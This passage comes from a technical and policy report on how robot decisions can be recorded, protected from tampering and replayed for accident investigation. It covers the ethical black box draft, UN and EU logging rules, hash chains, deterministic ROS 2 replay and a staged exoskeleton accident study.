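The 2022 draft standard for an ethical black box could supply the format that level 3 lacked. Winfield and colleagues define three types of record in it. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. All other entries are "robot data" records, which hold what the robot sensed and did. Each consists of short labelled fields, such as *actD* for the position demanded of an actuator, *actV* for its actual position, *camF* for a camera image and *decC* for a decision.

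A robot's recorder holds a fixed number of data records, *n*, set by the size of its storage. Once it has filled record *n*, it returns to record 1 and overwrites it, so it always holds the latest *n*. At one record every two seconds, a recorder with room for 43,200 records would hold the last 24 hours. If the robot hurt someone on a Friday evening and staff left it running until Monday, the recorder would have overwritten the records of the accident by Saturday night. To preserve them, someone has to stop the recorder or copy its contents before then.

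The field *decC* has two parts, a four-digit code for the robot's next action and a text giving the reason. The draft makes the whole field optional, and a record that includes the field can still omit the reason. A log can therefore comply without containing any decisions. Every sensor and actuator field is optional too. The only required fields in a robot data record are the record's size, the date and time, the time on the robot's own clock, and a checksum, so a recorder that wrote only these every two seconds would satisfy the draft.

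Robots differ, so there is a sensible reason to make most fields optional: a standard cannot demand infrared readings from a robot with no infrared sensor. But drafters can make a field compulsory for every robot that has the relevant part. The rules for event data recorders in cars, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, provide separately for vehicles that lack the sensor for a required element. Differences in hardware also don't justify making decision records optional, since every robot that chooses its own actions makes decisions. The draft works best with the investigators' ladder in IEEE 7001, because the ladder requires certain contents and the draft specifies how to record them.

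In the draft's example record, a two-wheeled robot logs eight infrared readings. Six are 0.05, and two from neighbouring sensors are 0.23 and 0.15. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected", and an investigator can see that the two higher readings agree with that reason. But only a comment printed beside the example explains that 0020 means turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right. The draft lets each manufacturer or operator choose its own codes, so an investigator also needs their list, which reduces the benefit of a common format.

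Timing is a bigger weakness for fast robots. By default the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and camera images perhaps every ten. In two seconds the simulated warehouse robot would run 20 decision cycles and, at walking pace, cover nearly three metres. A person could step out, be hit and fall between two entries. The defaults suit the slow social robots that Winfield and colleagues had in mind. A designer can shorten the intervals, but the recorder will then overwrite old records sooner.

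The draft, a first version circulated for comment, also contains small errors. Its example of a complete record omits the reading from the robot's own clock, although that field is required. It calls for a 64-bit checksum but allows eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits.

### The UN rule for automated vehicles

Regulators of road vehicles have gone further by requiring a recorder. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved a regulation on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) among the regulation's requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle, which leaves out warehouse robots.

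After the vote, the United Nations (2026) sent a notice on 30 July 2026 giving the countries that are party to the underlying treaty six months to object to the regulation, No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the process to take about a month. Some automated vehicles already need a DSSAD under an earlier rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane.

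A DSSAD keeps time-stamped events and time series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. The events include the activation and deactivation of the automated system, its departure from the conditions it was designed for, and its fallback responses when it can't continue normally. Each event takes only a few bytes. The time series hold continuous measurements from around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* says that the drafters moved this guidance into an annex of the regulation, with general requirements in the main body.

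GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April correction to the annex that made visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also shows that, before the vote, the drafters proposed inserting the word "Mandatory" in the relevant table of the final text. Because a trigger can't be predicted, a vehicle has to keep its most recent images in a temporary store at all times to supply the first seven seconds.

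The drafters chose the data to fit the DSSAD's primary purpose, which the working party in charge agreed was to monitor overall safety and to identify when the automated system was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Establishing liability could be a further use of the data but not the main goal. Timestamps for activation and deactivation give an almost complete record of when the system was in control, provided that the clock is right. A court can also match a dated record to a phone call or a traffic light's log. Ordinary event data recorders can't identify periods of control in the same way, since the rules for them on EUR-Lex leave out the date, time and location of the event.

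The reasons for the system's actions are harder to recover. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, argues that the DSSAD data make it possible to reconstruct the system's behaviour before, during and after a trigger. They can show, for example, whether it signalled and braked in response to a developing situation. If a driverless shuttle braked hard on an open road and a van hit it from behind, the record would show that the automated system was active and braking, and the images might show a plastic bag blowing across the road. The obvious explanation would be that the software mistook the bag for an obstacle, but a false radar return or a software fault at the same moment could have left the same record. An investigator could not rule these out without a record of what the software detected.

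That record may be hard to produce for some vehicles. In an October 2026 paper for the drafting group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. The concerns were limited visibility into the systems' decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group identify the issues first and then consider amending the rules. Draft terms from September 2026 for a second phase of work on the regulation would make a new group responsible for the DSSAD and give it until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. At the end of September 2026, the transfer of the DSSAD work still depended on a decision by the World Forum.

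Enforcement is also less clear-cut than a fixed list suggests. Japan's representative presented the draft rules in March 2026 and explained that they relied less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the session report. In September the UK pointed out that the regulation had no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements. The recorder is easier to check than most of the regulation, because an inspector can trigger it and read out the result.

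Investigators also need access to the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* sets out provisions requiring the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the vehicle stores them on board or elsewhere. If a vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show activations and deactivations of the ADS, though data protection rules may restrict access to the timestamps. This helps a driver who needs to prove that the car was driving itself.

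### Two EU laws with different lists

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes a much broader logging duty in far less detail. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, monitor it after sale, and oversee its operation. The Act names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use and the database searched. A robot's manufacturer therefore has to decide much of what is logged about its own product, at least until a technical standard settles which events count.

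Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires something else. Article 26 places a similar duty on whoever uses the system, such as the warehouse operator. Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act largely leaves cars to the separate law on vehicle approval, which includes the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) on fully automated vehicles.

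The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, comes closer to requiring a record of the decision itself. From 20 January 2027, it applies to machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is "fully or partially self-evolving". Their control systems must be able to record data on the safety-related decision-making process of software that performs a safety function. The manufacturer must ensure that these data are kept for one year after collection. A separate log of interventions in the machine and versions of safety software uploaded after sale must be kept for five years. Investigators will need this log to identify the program that was running on the day of an accident.

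The requirement to record the decision-making process goes further than the other legal duties described here, but it is limited in three ways. It applies only to safety functions, so it would cover software that stops a robot arm when a person approaches, but probably not the planner that sent the arm there. It also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which may or may not include a neural network whose parameters the maker froze before sale. Finally, the data are only for showing that the machine conforms to the regulation when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker would need some other legal route to obtain them.

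### Showing that nobody rewrote the log

The company that holds a robot's log is often the company that would have to pay for an accident, so a court needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log since the accident. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, written *H* below. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts for which such a function gives the same digest.

Suppose the warehouse robot writes three records.

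- *r₁*: 10:00:00.0, continue, aisle clear
- *r₂*: 10:00:00.1, stop, watchdog timeout
- *r₃*: 10:00:00.2, motors off, robot stationary

For each record the logger computes a digest that also takes in the previous digest:

*h₁ = H(r₁)*

*h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)*

*h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)*

After a worker walks into the robot, someone at the company replaces "watchdog timeout" in *r₂* with "pedestrian ahead", which makes the stop look like good judgement. An auditor recomputes the digest of the second record and finds that it no longer equals *h₂*. The forger can replace *h₂* as well, but then *h₃* is wrong, because the logger computed it from the old *h₂*. If the forger also replaces *h₃*, the chain is consistent again and the auditor finds no mismatch.

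The protection therefore depends on someone else holding a genuine copy of *h₃*. An auditor with that copy can detect whether any of the three records has been changed, deleted or reordered. If nobody else has a copy, the forger can also cut *r₃* off the end and leave a valid chain of two. A digital signature on *h₃* gives similar protection, but only if the forger can't access the signing key. A manufacturer that holds the signing key for its own robots can sign the altered version.

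When the recorder overwrites *r₁* with a new entry, an auditor can no longer compute *h₁*, which is needed to check *h₂*. The recorder therefore has to keep the digest of the last record it overwrote, so that the auditor can check the surviving part of the chain from there.

The ethical black box draft gives each record a checksum but does not chain the records together. The checksum comes from a non-cryptographic function, which Winfield and colleagues had not yet chosen. If an accident such as a failing memory chip scrambles a record, a 32-bit checksum will miss the damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases, and a 64-bit one far less often. But a checksum of this kind offers almost no defence against a forger, who can edit the record, run the same public function and write in the new result.

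Keeping the original checksum somewhere safe would not be enough either, because a forger could deliberately search for two records with the same checksum. If a checksum simply added up the digits, for example, collision risks of 0.70 and 0.07 would both give 7, and a forger could swap one for the other without changing the checksum. Real checksum functions catch that swap, but their designers optimised them to run fast and detect random errors. A cryptographic hash is designed to make the search infeasible, but it also needs the chain and the outside copy.

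Sending digests outside the company uses very little data. A common type of digest takes 32 bytes, so a robot that sent its latest one to an insurer or a safety authority every minute would transmit about 46 kilobytes a day. A forger could then safely rewrite only what the robot had logged since the last transmission. Those records might cover an accident, so the robot should also send a digest as soon as it detects a collision or a fault.

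Some researchers have used a blockchain for this, a chain of records that many computers copy and check so that no single owner can replace it unnoticed. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (2024) describes a recorder of this kind that Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built for mobile robots running the Robot Operating System, combined with a language model that explained the robot's behaviour from the recorded data. A blockchain makes most sense where the parties can't agree on anyone to hold the digests. A warehouse operator, its insurer and a regulator could get much the same protection by each keeping a copy of the latest digest.

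All these methods protect a record only after the robot writes it. If the software had written "pedestrian ahead" when the watchdog had actually cut the motors, the false reason would have entered the chain, and the auditor would have confirmed that nobody had altered it.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Six months of logs from 100,000 robots would take up 31.5 to 79 petabytes, assuming that each robot operates continuously and runs ten decision cycles a second. The estimate also assumes that each cycle produces a record of 2 to 5 kilobytes, which is enough for detections, probabilities, alternatives and a reason but not for raw images. Each robot would then write 20 to 50 kilobytes a second, or 315 to 790 gigabytes over six months (about 15.8 million seconds). Robots that worked one eight-hour shift a day would need a third of that space.

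Storing this much data is expensive for a whole fleet, but a single robot's share would fit on an ordinary disk. Raw sensor data take up far more space, and investigators need the raw scans to tell a person from a reflection. In one of the ROS 2 recording tests, the robot's cameras, laser scanner and other sources produced about 830 megabits a second, or 104 megabytes. At that rate, a single robot would fill 1.6 petabytes in six months, and twenty such robots would need as much storage as the lower estimate for the whole fleet's structured logs.

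Recording raw data only around a trigger, as a DSSAD does with images, greatly reduces the total. A 14-second window at the same rate takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so the total depends almost entirely on how often the trigger fires. One trigger a day for six months would add about 265 gigabytes per robot, roughly as much as the smaller estimate for the structured log. Twenty triggers a day would add more than 5 terabytes.

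Vehicle makers and their suppliers have objected to some of the triggers that UN rules already define for event recorders in lorries and buses. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), their trade associations, OICA and CLEPA, argue that three of these triggers are unreliable signs of a crash: a sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of a safety system. They consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for storing time series over several months. They would prefer to record when the vehicle detects a collision, together with either an optional trigger linked to the restraint system, which includes the airbags, or a new independent trigger.

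The objection is reasonable for crashes. A lorry in city traffic brakes sharply many times a week, and if each stop triggers a recording, a recorder of limited size may overwrite the recording of a crash. But the associations judge a trigger by how reliably it indicates a crash, and investigators also want to learn from near misses. If the van behind the shuttle had stopped in time, a recorder triggered only by a collision would have stored no time series of the braking, and the same fault might have gone unexplained until somebody was hurt.

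The problem is clearer with lower-speed robots. A worker who walks into a stationary warehouse robot may barely move it, so a trigger based on deceleration or impact could easily miss the injury. The assistance robot that failed to notice Rose's fall did nothing that would have set off a trigger. For cases like these, investigators need a continuous record, even a sparse one, and a way for a person to preserve it by pressing a button or making a call.

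An injured person may also need the logs for longer than six months. Under EU product liability law, they generally have three years to bring a claim, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A company that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could lawfully delete them well before that period ends, unless someone asks for them in time. The machinery rule's one year is longer, but still shorter than the period for bringing a claim.

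Keeping records longer increases the privacy risk to the people recorded, even if storage is cheap. The ethical black box format has fields for microphone recordings and camera images, and a robot in a home or a hospital would record people who never agreed to it. Winfield and colleagues ruled out all personal data in the log of their fictional hospital cleaning robot. This protects patients, but it could leave an investigator unable to establish whether a patient had been standing in the robot's path.

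## Running the decision again

A manufacturer can keep every record the law requires and still not have enough to work out what its robot decided. Replay tests whether the records are sufficient by running the same version of the software on the recorded inputs. If the software issues the same command, the records contained enough to recompute that action. Counting the recorded fields can't show this. TRACE's reconstructability score can be perfect even if the scan used to make the decision is missing, but a replay without the scan would fail.

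Replay can also recover data that nobody logged. Suppose the warehouse robot had stored its raw scans and commands but none of its detections. An engineer could rerun the software with extra logging and read off each detection and the collision risk. If the software had misclassified a reflection as a worker, the false detection would appear in the new log.

A matching action is weaker evidence about the cause. It shows that the recorded inputs were enough to produce the action, but something else may have produced it originally. For example, an overheating computer might stop the robot without the fault appearing in the recorded inputs. If the aisle was empty, the replayed robot would continue, and the mismatch would give the investigator a reason to look beyond the scans. If a worker was in view, the replayed software would stop for the worker, and the actions would match even though the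 fault caused the original stop.

### What has to be saved

A robot's software computes its next command from more than its latest sensor readings. The table lists what an engineer needs to replay a decision, with an example of what could go wrong without each item.

| What to save | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every input, with the time it reached each program | A program handles messages in a different order, or handles one it never received |
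| The software's state when the recording starts | A tracker that had followed a worker for ten seconds has no estimate of the worker's speed |
| The versions of the software and its neural networks | An update has already removed the error |
| Parameters, maps and other files | The stopping distance is now 1.5 metres instead of 2 |
| Random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator | The planner samples different candidate paths |
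| Readings of the clock | A check for outdated scans rejects all of them |

ROS developers drew up much of this list in *Deterministic replay and debugging*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum. One developer wanted to record a robot in operation and later reproduce all its calculations exactly. Another replied that the recorder should capture each program's messages as the program receives them, whereas ROS's recorder captured them from the sender's side. The recording must also include anything a program reads from the clock or a file. A second thread, *Fast, accurate, robust replay in ROS2*, warns that ROS 2 programs use the computer's own clock by default, which conflicts with playback, though developers can switch them to the recorded time.

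A replay needs the software's starting state, which is easy to overlook. Recorders overwrite their oldest data, so the surviving log usually begins mid-shift, when the software has already built up estimates of the robot's position and surroundings. The recorder would have to save a snapshot of that state periodically. Without a snapshot, an engineer could start the replay well before the accident and hope that the estimates settle before the replay reaches it.

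A neural network's output can differ slightly between runs even when everything in the table is available. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then changes the last digits of the result. This is usually harmless, but it could change the robot's action if a detection's confidence was very close to the threshold for stopping.

### The same messages in a different order

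The hardest thing to save for a robot running ROS 2 is the order in which its programs handled their messages. A program that sends a message does not wait for the receiver to finish with it. Each program consists largely of callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. If two messages arrive at nearly the same time, the program starts with whichever is ready first, which can depend on processor load, the network and how long other programs took.

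Suppose staff put up a new shelf beside a bend in the warehouse robot's route. The robot's planner stops for any object within two metres, unless the map shows the object as a fixture that the route already avoids. Once stopped, the robot waits for a worker to release it. A laser scan showing an object 1.5 metres away and a map update containing the new shelf are sent to the planner at the same moment, and each takes about five milliseconds to arrive.

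| Time | On the day | In the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | The planner handles the scan, finds an object where the map shows open floor, and stops | The planner handles the map update and adds the shelf |
| 6 ms | The planner handles the map update and adds the shelf, but the robot has already stopped | The planner handles the scan, matches the object to the shelf, and continues |

The software and the contents of both messages are the same in the two runs. An engineer who saw the replayed robot continue might wrongly conclude that a fault had caused the original stop. If the log contains only the messages and when they were sent, it is identical for both runs, so the log fails the condition for answering why the robot stopped.

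Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured how often such reversals happen. In one test, a program sent messages to two others. Each of these worked for a random time of up to 10 milliseconds, then passed a result to a fourth program, which handled the results in one order 49.0% of the time and in the other order otherwise.

They had chosen those working times to make the race close. Their second test used the Autoware reference system, a benchmark of 24 programs that copies the structure of the automated-driving software Autoware. Its planner receives six kinds of message, which makes 15 pairs. Across 20 runs of 60 seconds, how often one message came before the other varied by more than ten percentage points for 12 of the 15 pairs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed between some runs. The benchmark's programs do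 dummy arithmetic instead of driving, so the test shows that the order changes but not how often this would change a decision.

The timing of commands could matter a great deal on a real vehicle. Teper and colleagues describe earlier work on Autoware.Auto, a driving system built on ROS 2, by Bateni and others, who found that a car told to stop and then reverse might process the command to reverse before it had stopped.

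Messages can also be lost. In a master's thesis at Ulm University, *Enabling Reproducibility in ROS 2 by Ensuring Sequence Deterministic Callback Execution*, Otto (2023) explains that when a slow program's queue fills up, each new message pushes out the oldest one. Which messages survive depends on how busy the computer is, so playing a log back too fast can cause losses that never happened on the robot.

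### Three ways to fix the order

In 2026, three groups published ways to make ROS 2 software repeatable. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) runs all the programs in one process with a single thread. Callbacks run in the order they join a single queue, and the simulated clock jumps to the next timer only when the queue is empty. A slower processor takes longer but runs the callbacks in the same order.

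Sagmeister and colleagues built a test system to detect any change in the order of callbacks. Each callback mixed its own identity, the simulated time, the program's current state and any input into a running hash, so even one swap should change the final value. Each callback also paused for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. They ran the system 100 times on each of six processors, and all 600 runs ended with the same hashes.

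Another test ran KISS-ICP, which estimates a vehicle's movement from laser scans, on a recorded drive from the KITTI dataset. With ordinary ROS 2, its error varied noticeably from run to run on two of the processors and was always the same on a third. A small ARM processor was too slow to keep up with the scans, and the estimate failed altogether. With RSLCPP, every run on every processor gave the same result.

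The ARM result shows that an RSLCPP replay can hide the cause of an accident from an investigator. If a robot with that processor had lost track of its position and hit someone, the replay would have calculated the position correctly, because its clock waits for the computer to finish. RSLCPP can delay messages artificially to imitate a slow computer, but an engineer would need to know how slow the robot's computer had been at each moment.

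Most programs run under RSLCPP without changes to their source code, but engineers have to recompile them against a modified ROS 2 library. The programs cannot communicate with anything outside the process, and a callback that waits for a reply halts the whole simulation. A single complex run may take longer because nothing runs in parallel. Sagmeister and colleagues intend the tool for research, debugging and automated testing, and say it does not make robots in use more deterministic.

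Teper and colleagues' method could in principle run on the robot itself. Their tool reads a ROS 2 system's source code and generates a matching program in Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating software components. Every event gets a tag (*t*, *m*), where *t* is a logical time and *m* is a counter that orders events at the same *t*. Each component handles events in tag order, and a fixed rule in the program breaks ties. If the scan and the map update reached the planner with the same tag, the planner would always handle the same one first. The original callbacks run unchanged and can be spread over several processes or machines.

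With this method, the order was the same for all 15 pairs of messages in all 20 runs of the Autoware benchmark. However, the average delay between a laser scan and the resulting command was longer. After the first five seconds, ordinary ROS 2 averaged between 2.8 and 87.4 milliseconds depending on the run, because two timers had started at an arbitrary offset. Lingua Franca averaged about 101 milliseconds every time, during which a robot at walking pace moves about 14 centimetres. The worst delays were about 102 milliseconds for both.

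The tool rejects systems in which several programs publish on the same topic, a callback blocks while waiting for a reply, or the structure changes during the run. Teper and colleagues tested it on a desktop computer with no robot attached. If a robot ran this way and its log included the tag of each sensor reading, an investigator could work out the order of its callbacks from the tags. The method can't recover the order from the log of a robot that ran ordinary ROS 2.

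*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) makes programs communicate at fixed times. Each callback reads its input at a set time and publishes its output after a set delay, however long the computation takes. Each message then takes a set time to arrive. In the paper's example, a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds based on the latest objects detected in camera images. In ordinary ROS 2, a slow detector can make the planner use image 2 instead of the usual image 3. With fixed delays, the planner uses the same image in every run.

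A callback with nothing to publish sends an empty record, so no callback's activation depends on what another one computes. Which callbacks depend on which can therefore be determined before the run. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour does not depend on the processor or scheduling, whereas Sagmeister and colleagues have only test results for RSLCPP. The proof assumes that each callback always gives the same output for the same input, time and internal state. A planner that draws random numbers without a saved seed would break that assumption.

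The dependencies also let the simulator run callbacks out of order and in parallel without changing the result. Huang and colleagues simulated ten seconds of activity in a fleet of 64 copies of the Autoware benchmark, which took 228 seconds with callbacks run one at a time and 1.0 second on 256 processor cores. The simulator was also 2.6 times as fast as one that made all cores wait for each other at the end of each time window. Users don't need to recompile anything, but must supply the delays. The simulator does not yet support programs with several publishers on one topic or systems whose structure changes during a run.

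The experiments used delays derived from the programs' timer periods, not from measured running times. This is reasonable for testing a design, which mainly requires every test to use the same delays, but an investigator has to reproduce what happened on a day when the delays varied.

### Replaying a log from the field

All three methods give a repeatable order, but none identifies the order the robot actually used. In the shelf example, each could replay the two messages so that the robot continues every time, even though the real robot stopped. Any consistent order may be enough for software testing, but an accident investigation needs the original one.

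ROS 2's recorder doesn't reliably preserve the order in which the planner handled messages. Since version 0.26.0 (ROS, 2024), the recorder has used the send and receive times supplied by the messaging layer. The *Release Kilted Kaiju* notes describe a playback option to order messages by either time, with receive time as the default. But the recorder is a separate subscriber, so its receive times may differ from the planner's, and the planner may not have handled a message as soon as it arrived.

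A better source is a trace of the callbacks. Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) argue that recording messages alone gives too little information about what happens inside the programs. They built ros2_tracing, a set of tools that collects this information with little overhead and is meant to be suitable for real-time systems. Teper and colleagues used it to capture when each callback started in their experiments. With such a trace from a robot, an engineer would know the order in which the planner handled the scan and the map update. The engineer would then need a replay tool that could enforce that order.

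Partial versions of such tools exist. The developer who started the forum thread later described a prototype that reproduced a calculation very sensitive to timing. Another participant recommended rr, a program that records and replays a single process, but nobody in the thread reported trying it on a whole ROS system. An Apex.AI employee wrote that the company's version of ROS 2 offered deterministic replay as a proprietary feature. A court might want an independent expert to be able to repeat the result without buying the manufacturer's tool.

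If the order is lost, an engineer can try every order that fits the timestamps. The shelf example has only two. One leads to a stop and the other does not, so the recorded stop fits only one of them, assuming that nothing else caused it. If both led to a stop, the lost order would not matter. The number of possible orders grows quickly, so fast simulation helps with the search. Six messages that arrive together can be handled in 720 orders, and two such groups in over half a million.

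Real logs also have gaps. Otto's orchestrator, a replay tool, holds back each message until the receiving program is ready for it. In simulation, it made the output of a vehicle-tracking program identical to the last bit but increased the running time by about 73%. Otto then recorded a log from the simulator and randomly dropped and reordered messages, as might happen on a real vehicle. The test worked when messages were only out of order. When messages were missing, he could not use the tracking program at all, because it waited for a complete set of measurements and sometimes published several results at once, which the orchestrator could not match to the right inputs.

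Otto also had to add a special mode to the vehicle's planning program for use with the orchestrator, because the program normally ran its calculations outside ROS callbacks. He acknowledges that this makes the tests less relevant, since some faults may appear only in the normal mode. An investigator would have the same problem with any replay that required changes to the robot's software.

### Scoring a replay

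None of these sources defines a score for how closely a replay matches what a robot did in the field. One simple candidate is the repeat rate:

*repeat rate* = (replays that give the recorded action) ÷ (all replays)

If the robot stopped in 51 of 100 replays of the shelf example, the repeat rate would be 0.51, and an engineer should suspect that the order of messages varied. Even if all 100 replays matched, the true rate of mismatches could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the replays are independent. With a deterministic tool such as RSLCPP, further replays add no information because they all give the same result.

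The repeat rate should be measured mainly on the cycles in which the robot changed what it was doing. A robot that drives down a clear aisle for a minute and then stops makes 600 decisions, of which perhaps 599 are to continue. Software that ignored the scans and always continued would match 99.8% of the decisions, missing only the decision to stop, which is the one under investigation.

Another possible measure is the time of first divergence, the earliest moment when the replayed command differs from the recorded one by more than a chosen tolerance. A replay that covers the minute before a collision and diverges after 3 seconds probably has the wrong starting state or software version. If it diverges after 58 seconds, the engineer can look for a missing or reordered message near that point. Comparing the replayed and recorded messages between programs can also show which program diverged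 first.

Commands after the first divergence are unreliable. The recorded scans come from a robot that stopped, so if the replayed robot keeps moving, it still receives scans from the position it has left.

The closest existing methods compare runs of the same software with one another. Teper and colleagues' "order drift" measures how much the order of two callbacks varies between runs. Otto plotted the tracking error at each time step and the differences between runs, which shows when the runs begin to diverge. Either method could compare a replay with a field log if the robot had logged the same quantities.

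### Changing one input

Once a replay reproduces the recorded action, an engineer can change one input and run the decision again, which is called counterfactual replay. According to Temel's worked entry, the robot would have slowed instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2.0 metres away. An engineer could test this by changing the distance from 1.5 to 2.1 metres. If the robot still stopped in the replay, the logged condition would be wrong. Researchers use a similar test on models that write out their reasoning. They edit the text and see whether the answer changes.

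Editing a raw scan takes more care than editing a distance. If an engineer only deletes the points that came from the worker, the scan has a hole where the laser would have hit the shelf or wall behind. A neural network may not have been trained on scans with such holes, and could react to the hole instead of to the worker's absence. The engineer has to replace those points with what the scanner would have measured without the worker there.

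An engineer can rerun a single decision without simulating the world, because all its inputs were logged. But to find out whether the worker would have escaped injury if the robot had slowed earlier, the engineer also needs to know where the robot would have gone next, what its sensors would have detected there and how the worker would have reacted. The engineer has to simulate these events because they never happened and so aren't in any log.

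Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, measured how well simulated outcomes matched real ones in two simple tasks. They ran 20,000 simulated attempts to place one cube on another, rather than replaying a robot's software, and learned a causal model of which conditions affected success. The cube's horizontal offset and drop height mattered, but its colour did not. After a failure, their method searches for the smallest change in conditions that would have made success likely. In one example, the robot dropped a cube from 5 centimetres with a sideways offset of 1.5 centimetres, and the predicted chance of success was 58%. A lower drop raised this to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had dropped the cube from too high.

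They then compared the model with 180 real attempts on each of two robots. Agreement between the predicted and observed probabilities scored 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. In a second task, dropping a ball into a container, the score was 72%. In the cube task, the model was least accurate for higher drops, because the real success rate began to fall at lower heights than the model predicted. In the ball task, it was least accurate for a plate, perhaps because the real plate was not perfectly flat. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro consider this a reasonable match. But a simulation of a worker stepping out of a robot's way has to model much more than two cubes on a table, so a court should give its result less weight than a rerun of the robot's own decision.

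Engineers can also keep the inputs and change the software. Polymath Robotics' *Replay Testing* is a ROS 2 framework that feeds recorded data into a developer's programs and checks their outputs automatically. After an accident, a manufacturer could use it to see whether a proposed repair would have changed the robot's command. But an investigator has to keep the old version of the software to find the cause.

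Replaying a decision does not by itself explain it, but it lets people experiment on the decision. If a neural network stops the robot in 100 replays out of 100, the repetition alone does not reveal what in the image made it stop. To investigate, people can pause the decision halfway, look at the intermediate results and change one input at a time. If the robot continues when the worker is removed from the scan but still stops when anything else is removed, then the stop depended on the worker, for this software and these inputs. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's explanations similarly contrast what happened with a nearby case that would have turned out differently.

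Changing one input at a time can still mislead. Suppose the scan showed a worker on the left and a reflection on the right, and the software would have stopped the robot for either. If the engineer removes only one of them from the scan, the robot still stops for the other, which suggests that the removed object made no difference. The robot continues only if the engineer removes both.

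## Asking investigators to find out what happened

Engineers can misread a replay, as with the scan that contained both a worker and a reflection, and they can misread a log just as easily. A robot keeps records so that someone can later give a correct account of what it did. The most direct test of those records is to give people the evidence from an accident whose cause the testers already know and see whether they find that cause.

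Unlike a log score or a replay, this kind of test requires investigators to notice the relevant log entry, understand it and reconcile it with what witnesses tell them. Engineers have long staged crashes with dummies, but dummies can't give witness statements, as Winfield and colleagues point out. They instead stage robot accidents with volunteers, then bring in investigators to question them.

### A scuffle and a fall in Bristol

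In February 2024, volunteers acted out a warehouse accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. One of them, playing a worker called Paul, wore an exoskeleton with a motor at each elbow to help him lift boxes. In the script, Paul and his co-worker Mike argue and then scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and carries on lifting without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. The manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement, while Paul says that the exoskeleton stopped responding.

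The true cause was a loss of power, which the project team had planned. They disconnected the exoskeleton while the volunteer was not moving a box. Only the volunteer knew the whole script. The others knew their own roles and improvised their words. Two investigators arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot it involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed six people and then examined the data from the exoskeleton's ethical black box.

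This recorder stored 12 values once a second. Four came from sensors that measured muscle activity in the biceps and triceps of each arm, and two were the signals that activated the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a fault on the day, the recorder did not store the muscle-sensor readings.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but the investigators had little confidence in this without the muscle readings. Even complete data might not have settled the question. A shove can take less than a second, so an arm could have straightened and bent again between two readings, and a push from the shoulder need not move the elbow at all.

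The published script also includes both men's versions of the scuffle but doesn't establish which is true, so there is no correct answer to judge the investigators against. Low confidence was arguably the best result they could have reached. They did find the correct answer for Paul's fall, concluding with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power and that Paul had broken the company's safety rules by working alone.

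### What the zeros could mean

The investigators inferred the power loss from the recorder's data, which all dropped to zero at the time of the fall. Winfield and colleagues call this "clear and unambiguous evidence", but they are more accurate later in the paper, where they recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry because a fault in the recorder could also produce an all-zero record.

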